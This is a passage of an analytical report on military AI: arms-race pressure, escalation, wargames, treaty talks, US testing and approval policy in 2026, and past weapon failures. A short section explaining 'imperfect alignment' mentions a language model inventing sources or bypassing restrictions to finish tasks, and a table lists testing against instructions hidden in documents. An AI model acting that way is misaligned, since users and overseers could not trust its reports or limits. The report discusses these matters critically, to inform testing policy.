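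American statements about China need the same care. The National Security Commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. The commission used this forecast to argue for rigorous testing and for warning other states that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident. An official in a hurry could instead conclude that testing is a handicap. According to Scharre, senior American defence leaders have at times described safety and ethics as a burden that their adversaries don't have. If the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is any guide, even an unproven belief that China skips tests could lead American officials to skip them too.

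China's political system gives its leaders reasons for both caution and haste in fielding military AI, so it is a poor guide to which they will choose. Horowitz notes that authoritarian leaders want central control of force, which should make them reluctant to delegate decisions to machines. But they also distrust their own soldiers, and a loyal few could command a large robotic force from one headquarters. He expects this distrust to outweigh the reluctance in the long run, especially in Leninist states such as China. His argument is about incentives and isn't evidence of how carefully the Chinese military tests its software.

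### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre argues that competition in military AI is not an arms race, but that believing it is one can still lead states to cut testing. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which rivalry causes abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at the same time. Military budgets historically grew by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. Bloomberg Government put American spending on military AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre called this "nowhere near large enough" for an arms race.

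The US administration has since requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027. That is about 11 times the 2020 figure and would be nearly 8% of a $700 billion budget. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 figure covers research on AI of every kind and the request covers autonomous weapons and equipment. By August 2026, Congress had not agreed to anything close to the request.

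Wallace's test also depends on total military spending on both sides, so one American programme can't show whether it is met. In 2026, Kempkey and colleagues still list low spending as a reason to doubt the arms-race label, but they rely on Scharre's 2021 article. The spending half of Scharre's argument now needs new figures, including Chinese ones. "Nowhere near" is already too strong for what the US administration wants to spend, though it may still fit what Congress approves.

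The other half of the argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Scharre supports it with the example of the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

However, the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a rival. The case shows that officials will skip tests even without a race, but not how many more they would skip in one. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

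### How smaller wars add to the demand

Armed forces feel pressure from wars fought by others as well as from rivals' programmes, and a weapon that works in combat is more persuasive than one that works in a simulation. Kempkey and colleagues examine how "non-great-power conflict" feeds competition among the great powers. Their term covers civil wars, proxy wars and any war in which at least one side is not a great power, so it includes Russia's war in Ukraine.

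Kempkey and colleagues use Ukraine as their main example. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles before diving onto its target, carries a commercial Nvidia computer module to recognise the target in the last part of its flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister. That figure doesn't show how many were real targets. Neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms, but Kempkey and colleagues judge that the war has cut development cycles from years to months.

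China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield experience and coordinate purchases. North Korea agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Iranian-designed Shahed drones. Lessons from using Shaheds in Ukraine have also shaped weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Pentagon officials similarly cited Ukraine's cheap drones as a model for the US Replicator programme.

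Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this faster development raises the risk of war between great powers. Arms races are most dangerous between established rivals, such as the United States and China. But cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, and weapons that favour the defender may make a war less likely. Much of the current spending on autonomy might also have happened without the war in Ukraine. They conclude that the added risk of a great-power war is plausible but possibly modest, and their ratings cover the direction of the effect, not its size.

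Their caution about war doesn't weaken the case that the war in Ukraine creates pressure to field AI early. That pressure may even be stronger than what a wargame can produce, because nobody can dismiss a destroyed tank as an adjudicator's guess. But the evidence from Ukraine is about particular drones in one war, and it may not hold for the Taiwan Strait.

### Escalation at machine speed

The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of wars without ever fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to time, since leaders had hours to decide and had built up ways to communicate over decades of crises. Automated weapons could remove much of that time. An accident between two groups of armed, uncrewed boats might unfold like this:

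1. A red boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing vessel. Blue's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and fires.
2. Red's boats have orders to return fire, and do so within seconds. They also send an alert to every other red system nearby.
3. Blue's network detects the wider response and assigns more weapons to it.
4. An officer on each side gets a first report several minutes later. Each report says that the other side is attacking, and by then that is true.

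After the first misjudgement, every system did what its owners had approved. If the boats exchange fire every five seconds and it takes ten minutes to reach a minister, 120 exchanges could happen before anyone with the authority to stop them knows about the first.

Scharre compares this to financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", sudden steep falls in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. No regulator could impose a similar pause on states. The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trading program can keep selling all day, but a boat runs out of missiles, so a clash between a few boats would probably end on its own. It would be much more serious if the boats could call on other weapons through a network like JADC2.

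Armed forces already let machines fire without waiting for a person in a few narrow cases, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles. Scharre considers these uses necessary but worries about extending them to larger areas of war, because each side may feel forced to automate more to keep up. Both sides would then have less control, without either gaining an advantage.

Software that only gives warnings can cause a slower version of the same problem. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Dennis Phua argues that AI can help militaries detect a movement much faster without helping them understand it as quickly. Leaders may then take precautions before they know what they are responding to. If Taiwan's partners put forces on alert because software has flagged unusual Chinese air activity, China may mistake the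 alert for preparation to fight.

Phua proposes asking four questions before anyone acts on such a warning: is the response visible to others, can leaders reverse it, does it commit them to something, and does it close off other options? He offers an argument and some historical parallels, but no data. Still, his proposal would require very few resources and, unlike most proposals about military AI, would help even if the software worked perfectly.

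### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

RAND used a wargame to explore these problems in conventional crises and conflicts, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. Players had autonomous systems and could choose settings that gave humans more or less control over them.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve. This tactic works badly with software because an opponent can't see the setting and may miss the signal, while the player who chose it has already removed the person who could have stopped a mistake.

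RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. It judged that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Deterrence used to involve only people trying to influence other people. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article that discusses the study adds three cases: people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring each other.

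The wargame shows that experienced players can produce a sequence like the one with the boats. Like the Taiwan games, it can't show how often that would happen. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. It also recommends evaluating new systems' potential to cause escalation, a test that a drone could fail even if it hits every target.

### The CSIS experiment

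CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more sceptical of the alarm about AI. In early 2023 CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups. Both got the same briefing, except that one group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and the other was told those capabilities were unknown. Purple's moves followed a script that steadily escalated the crisis.

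In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple hit a naval base and an airfield with cruise missiles and killed four of Green's advisers. In the third, Purple struck Green's own satellites, radars and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in most of what it measured. Players in both groups combined diplomacy with other forms of pressure, applied about the same amount of pressure overall, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. In discussion, both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis down. CSIS concludes that these results run counter to the claim that AI triggers a security dilemma.

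The third round was a significant exception. Players who didn't know what Purple's AI could do chose more aggressive conventional strikes, which some defended as "escalating to de-escalate". Players who had an estimate of the AI's capabilities chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. If this result is right, secrecy about military software is itself a danger once fighting has begun.

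Neither the reassuring result nor the worrying one is very secure. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference. CSIS also reported at least six comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and a version in which the rival has no AI. Without that version, the experiment compares known AI with unknown AI, and can't show whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous.

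The experiment also left out machines reacting to each other, which caused the trouble in RAND's game. Purple followed a script, and Green's players had time to talk. The two studies are compatible, because experienced people who have time to think may handle a crisis sensibly whatever they know about a rival's AI, while autonomous weapons may still start a fight before those people meet. CSIS's statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes further than its experiment can support.

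### States that doubt they could retaliate

Horowitz considers the most dangerous case, the use of AI in nuclear forces. He argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). A state that is sure its missile submarines would survive can wait while people check a warning, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes has a reason to automate its warning systems, or even the launch. On this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States.

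Russia fits this pattern less well. President Putin has spoken of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a huge nuclear weapon, while the US Air Force planned to keep a crew in its B-21 bomber. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This motive differs somewhat from doubt that it could retaliate.

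Conventional AI can also create this doubt, because networks of drones and sensors might one day track the mobile launchers and submarines on which a second strike depends. If the United States built such a network to find ships near Taiwan, Beijing could see it as practice for finding missile launchers. Horowitz thinks these fears greatly exceed what the technology can do. Launchers move while the attacker is still passing on their positions, and the attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once. Small underwater drones have too little power and communicate too poorly to follow submarines across an ocean. But states decide how much to automate based on what they believe a rival can do, so the fear could affect those decisions long before the technology works.

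Automated warning is risky partly because developers would have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks, as nobody has data on real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, and people had to assess each one. If software had handled these alarms without human review and been right 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong response would have been about 68%.

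Horowitz also presents the counterargument that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons, so both have strong reasons not to automate carelessly. Good warning software might also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think.

Horowitz reconciles the two sides with a cycle of trust. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is most dangerous. After some failures, they may trust it too little and miss its benefits. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Rushing software into service to meet a deadline makes people more likely to use it in the first stage, before experience has corrected their expectations. This is a theory, and Horowitz says the evidence to test it doesn't exist yet.

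### Agreements between states

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom have made similar commitments, but Russia does not appear in Horowitz's list of states that have. The commitment is hard to rely on because no outsider can check whether a state is keeping it. It also allows AI in early warning, so an officer could approve a launch because faulty software had reported an attack, and the decision would still count as human control. In 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain proposed going further, with legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command.

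The broadest voluntary measure is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It sets out shared norms but is not binding. By spring 2026, when Horowitz's article appeared, 60 countries had endorsed it.

Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and tell each other when something went wrong. In the accident with the boats, the agreement would give blue a recognised way to say that its first shot was a mistake. Red might not believe blue, since a software fault is hard to prove. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. It remains a proposal, and he suggests building it on the existing talks between the United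 States and China about incidents at sea, while academics from both countries discuss AI safety unofficially.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have the widest support but have produced the least. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a plan to negotiate a draft treaty by 2028 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

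The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to American opposition as well. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. The Pentagon's Taiwan planning has centred on 2027, so even if the talks succeed, the first drones bought for that date will be in service before any rules exist.

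## How the push for speed changes testing and approval

Until states agree on rules for autonomous weapons, the main safeguard against fielding one too early is the testing and approval each government requires for its own weapons. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set new priorities for that process in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a memorandum on uses from office software to battle management. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The strategy affects testing through deadlines, monthly reports, waivers and budgets, but doesn't abolish any test.

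### What the strategy requires

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to measure how fast projects put AI into use. Seven "pace-setting projects", including the simulation project Ender's Foundry, must report their speed to the deputy secretary every month. The CDAO also ranks a larger group of AI projects by speed and impact. A project leader who spends two months testing software with real operators will have little progress to show in two of the monthly reports, and a serious fault found in testing will make the third look worse. Ranking by impact should help, because a system that fails in the field achieves little, but impact takes longer to measure than speed.

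Hegseth also directed the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the Pentagon to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. His reason was that models are improving too quickly for troops to rely on ones that are months old. If testers can't get a model before its release, they have at most 30 days to test it.

The strategy mentions test and evaluation by name only once, in an ambiguous sentence about eliminating "blockers". It refers to blockers "to" data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and several other activities, which could mean whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of those policies. Hegseth was no clearer in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, where his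 words could support either more equipment for testers or fewer tests. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated barriers to test and evaluation as "operational risks" and was "blowing up these barriers".

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Some requirements probably should be waived. Before software can run on a military network, an official must grant it an authorisation to operate, and Hegseth wants each part of the Pentagon to accept the others' authorisations instead of repeating the review. That could save weeks without removing any test of how well the software works. But the board could also waive a trial with operators to save the same amount of time, and the strategy doesn't require it to publish what it waives.

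Under the last of these provisions, the Pentagon's director of cost assessment will review the funding of exercises and experiments that don't "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". More exercises with AI should produce more badly needed evidence about how untried systems perform with real troops. But some exercises should leave AI out. A staff that never practises without its targeting software won't know how to work when jamming cuts it off, and analysts can't tell how much the software helps unless they compare exercises with and without it. If officials apply the review to wargames too, organisers will have a financial reason to include AI whether or not the scenario calls for it.

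### The risks of "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth told officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned language model might make up a source to satisfy its user, or bypass a restriction to finish a task. The strategy doesn't define the word, which officials also use for agreement between offices, but the technical meaning fits better in a passage about fielding AI.

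Read that way, Hegseth's sentence accepts that some systems will enter service with faults in how they behave. This is reasonable up to a point, since no system is free of faults. But the sentence compares the total risk of slowness with the total risk of faults, while a tester has to decide whether one more week of work is worth the delay. Suppose a month's delay does 100 units of harm and fielding a system untested does 60. The risks of slowness then outweigh the risks of faults. But if a one-week test adds 25 units of harm through delay and removes 40 of the 60 units from faults, total harm falls from 60 to 45, so the test is worth running, even though an official who treated the sentence as a rule would skip it.

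The sentence also covers every use of AI, from drafting memos to selecting targets, and Hegseth does not estimate either risk for any of them. In the race model's terms, he assumes that enmity and decisiveness are both high, which are the conditions under which equal rivals cut safety most.

### What stayed in force

The strategy left Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, in place. The latest publicly known version dates from January 2023. Its aim is for commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to the US Department of Defense, certain autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The Pentagon also created a working group to help with these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*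 (2023).

The directive is more permissive than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping the same basic structure, including some waivers and ambiguous terms.

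The deputy secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. Either no proposal had met the conditions or officials had waived the review each time, so nobody yet knew how strict it would be in practice. Planners who want a programme ready for a war in 2027 could easily claim an urgent military need.

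The directive and the Pentagon's manual on testing AI are departmental policies, not laws. Under the strategy's wording, the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive large parts of them. But the directive gives its own waiver power to the deputy secretary, and the strategy doesn't explain how the two powers fit together.

The board can't waive testing that Congress requires. Federal law has long barred major weapons programmes from full-rate production until they complete operational tests under realistic conditions. That law is aimed at the most expensive programmes, so it covers a new fighter but probably not a software update or a fleet of 1,000 drones at $500,000 each. Testing therefore has the least legal protection for the cheap, quickly updated systems that the strategy favours.

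### One language model in 30 days

Suppose a company releases a new language model on 1 March. Staff at a military headquarters already use the previous model to sort intelligence reports and draft lists of possible targets, which officers then check. The company gives the Pentagon no early access, so testers have only from 1 March to 31 March. The times below are rough guesses, but they differ by enough to support the conclusion.

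| Test | Time needed | Fits in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions with known answers | Hours to days | Yes |
| Comparison with the old model on saved tasks | Days | Yes |
| Attempts to trick the model with instructions hidden in documents | One to two weeks | Yes, for known tricks |
| Trial with staff, using the complete targeting software | Several weeks | Only a small one |
| Study of whether tired officers still catch the model's errors | Months | No |
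| Monitoring for drift as the enemy changes its methods | Months of real use | No |

The first two rows apply only if somebody has already prepared the questions and saved the tasks. Testers could then learn within a week whether the new model is generally better than the old one. That is valuable, and human graders would have taken much longer. The tests that don't fit into that week mostly concern the people who use the model and the conditions they work in. Automation bias is one of the main dangers of a decision-support system, and a list of questions with known answers can't measure it.

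Rare errors are also hard to rule out in a month. To be 95% confident that a model makes a certain serious mistake less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks in a row without that mistake. Grading the answers might take an afternoon if software can do it, but 1,000 hours if an intelligence analyst has to spend 20 minutes checking each one. Finishing those checks in three weeks would take eight or nine analysts working full time.

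The Pentagon's manual on testing AI excludes language models, so it doesn't settle which of these tests to run. Testers also can't always finish the longer tests after deployment. If the company releases a new model every three months and the study of tired officers takes four months, the results will describe a model the Pentagon has already replaced. The results would still be useful, since officers' habits change more slowly than software, but someone would have to check that the new model makes similar kinds of mistakes.

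Task-based certification is one way to meet the 30-day deadline when there isn't time for all the tests. On 31 March the headquarters could start using the new model to draft routine reports, and keep the old one in the targeting software until the longer trials are finished. The strategy doesn't forbid this, but Hegseth wants the latest models deployed "across all echelons", and a project leader who holds one back will do worse on the monthly measures of speed.

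The strategy's alternative to long testing is "continuous field experimentation", in which operators use a system, report problems within days and receive frequent updates. This can uncover faults that laboratory tests would miss. It works best when mistakes do little harm and someone notices them, so it suits the routine reports much better than the target lists.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for both faster deployment and thorough evidence that AI systems work as they should. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It also directs them to test rigorously and ensure that their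 AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

A system is "robust" if it keeps performing in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". For the model released on 1 March, that would mean testing it on unfamiliar kinds of reports, in a theatre its developers never considered and against an enemy trying to deceive it, and little of that could be done in a month.

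The memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. The secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Public reporting doesn't make clear whether officials met either deadline. The test methods may be partly classified, so outsiders might never be able to judge them.

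Supporters of the memorandum think the two aims are compatible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to give troops the most advanced and reliable AI while ensuring responsible use. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, and he approves of the government building its own means of testing. Biden's policy had sent the most advanced models through voluntary testing at a civilian standards body. Michael Horowitz, in a separate assessment in the same article, sees more continuity than change and likes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility for how they use AI. His main doubt is whether this administration will follow its own policy.

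Critics expect speed to take priority over caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. A harsher critique from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients that the new version of Directive 3000.09 could radically change the American approach to AI in war, while Just Security argued that the directive's definitions need only an update.

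In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of old barriers long overdue but think the Pentagon hasn't built what should replace them. They are right that the memorandum directs no funding to assurance. Even the planned test range for AI depends on whether Congress pays for it. They also say that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, which needs qualifying because it does assign the work on test methods. They are wrong that it requires the deployment of new models within a month. The 30-day deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy.

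Their criticism also applies to the two documents together. An official who has to follow both must meet a deployment deadline measured in days, but has no minimum amount of testing to complete. When the deadline conflicts with the need for testing, inadequate testing will be much less obvious than a missed deadline.

### Limits set by the vendor

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can also limit how the Pentagon uses it, at least if both sides agree to the limits in the contract. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. The company challenged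 the designation in court, and on 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

Hegseth's strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. Memorandum 11 goes further by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable or substantially change a system without the government's approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for test and evaluation.

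The Pentagon has a good argument for this. A commander can't plan around software that a company might switch off during a war, and elected officials have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how the armed forces fight. But a model can be unfit for a lawful use. Someone who accepts autonomous weapons can still think that a particular language model shouldn't control one. Without the vendor's limit, only the Pentagon's own testing and approval would keep an unfit model from controlling a weapon, so the quality of both matters more than before.

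### Who does the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office for operational test and evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons, to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. He argued that some of its work was redundant. That may be true, but the cut came only months before the strategy created many more systems to test.

The office responsible for AI has similar problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the CDAO's Responsible AI Division in *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026). The division's job is to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By then the Pentagon had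 378 known uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division. That ratio exaggerates the problem because the individual services do most of the work on their own systems, but three people can't help much with 378 projects.

In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The completion rate of 55% was just below the 56% that the department had aimed to reach by fiscal year 2024, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also had no measure of whether the finished tasks were making AI more trustworthy. Meanwhile, the deputy secretary was due to receive monthly reports on the speed of the leading projects.

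A council that coordinates this work across the Pentagon didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary, but that August the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also runs the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive responsible AI rules, so the official who oversees responsible AI now works for the head of that board.

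GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Field experimentation depends on monitoring, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that three of the ten didn't know whether they would monitor their system's output continuously after deployment. The other seven expected to. Four of the ten had not identified any operational risks. Bot Mutiny added that the Marine Corps couldn't get responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force found vendors' models opaque. GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before the strategy, and warns that ten cases can't represent the whole department.

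The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. But CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising. Recruiting may be hard anyway. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials across the federal government said they had trouble finding AI experts to evaluate companies' proposals.

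The number of models to test has grown at the same time. On 1 May 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon expanded the list of companies whose advanced AI it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon didn't expand its evaluation staff or equipment to match. If each company released four models a year, testers would receive a new one about every 11 days, and two or three would be in their 30-day period at any time. Having eight vendors does improve safety in one way, because a headquarters can switch models if one turns out to be faulty.

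The seven leading projects were supposed to hold their first demonstrations by 9 July. The Pentagon missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The delay suggests that testing rules weren't the only obstacle, since the Pentagon had gained the power to waive most of them six months earlier. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that short evaluations could slow adoption, because operators stop using a system once it makes errors that nobody warned them about.

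The Pentagon has kept looking for approval processes to shorten. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports that a memo Hegseth reissued in November 2026 aimed to reform the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones. The case for a faster process is easy to make for these weapons because drones can kill troops while officials deliberate.

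### What Congress has done

Congress has so far asked mainly for information. Under section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Having to justify a waiver in writing may make officials think harder before granting it. But the Pentagon could field and use the weapon before the notice arrives. The section also appears to cover only waivers under the directive, so Congress might not hear about it if the Barrier Removal Board waived a trial of a language model.

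Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of Memorandum 11 into law, including the new rules on autonomous weapons once they exist, and to pay for independent evaluation. The board could then no longer waive the assurance requirements, because it can waive only rules that are not set by statute.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that also proposed the new wargaming centre, suggested two specific laws in April 2026. One would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it wouldn't apply to defences that must react at once, such as missile defences. Five seconds is enough to stop an obvious mistake but not to check a target, and at that rate one officer could approve 720 attacks an hour. The rule would also be hard to apply over the Taiwan Strait, where planners want autonomy because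 they expect jamming to cut the link to the person who would decide. Commanders there would probably waive it.

Under the group's other proposal, a company would have to show, before winning a contract, that its system meets standards for robustness, human oversight and other qualities. It would also have to document the tests it ran, the system's known failures and the uses the system suits. Officers could then learn about likely faults before relying on the system. But this certification would cover only the model the company had at the time. If the Pentagon replaces that model within 30 days of each new release, the certification will soon be out of date unless the law also requires new tests for every replacement.

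## What happens when systems are fielded before they are ready

An out-of-date certificate does harm only if the new model fails in a way the missing tests would have caught. Earlier military systems have failed because they met conditions testers hadn't reproduced, or because operators trusted them too much or too little. Other faults appeared only after engineers connected machines that worked well on their own. Software can also repeat one small error thousands of times before anyone notices. Haste contributed to some of these failures, but thoroughly tested weapons have failed in the same ways.

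### Conditions unlike the tests

Skydio, a Californian company, sent hundreds of small reconnaissance drones to Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022, and Russian jamming knocked many of them off course. In April 2024 its chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted to The Wall Street Journal that the drone had not done well at the front and that American drones in general had a poor reputation there. Skydio then took advice from Ukrainian users and built a successor, the X10, which can switch radio frequencies to escape jamming. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that Altius attack drones, made by the weapons company Anduril, had crashed and missed their targets so often that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using them in 2024.

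Skydio's drone was a finished product designed for customers who seldom encounter jammers, so haste probably explains little of its failure. A week of testing beside a powerful jammer would probably have revealed the problem, even if another year of flights in California might not have.

Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, did no better, although the US Army had used it since 2007. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it and only 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Testers could have foreseen jamming in general, but a good result against one jammer would soon have been outdated.

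Bad weather can make image recognition less accurate. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. According to figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. The software has changed since then, so these figures may not reflect its current accuracy, but they show why a single average is a poor guide. An officer who knew only the 60% figure would have expected Maven to be more than twice as accurate in bad conditions as it was.

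### Operators who trust a system too much or too little

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed and flight path. The crew can either decide when to fire or switch the system to an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it.

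On 23 March the software labelled one track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed the label and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes:

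- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft.
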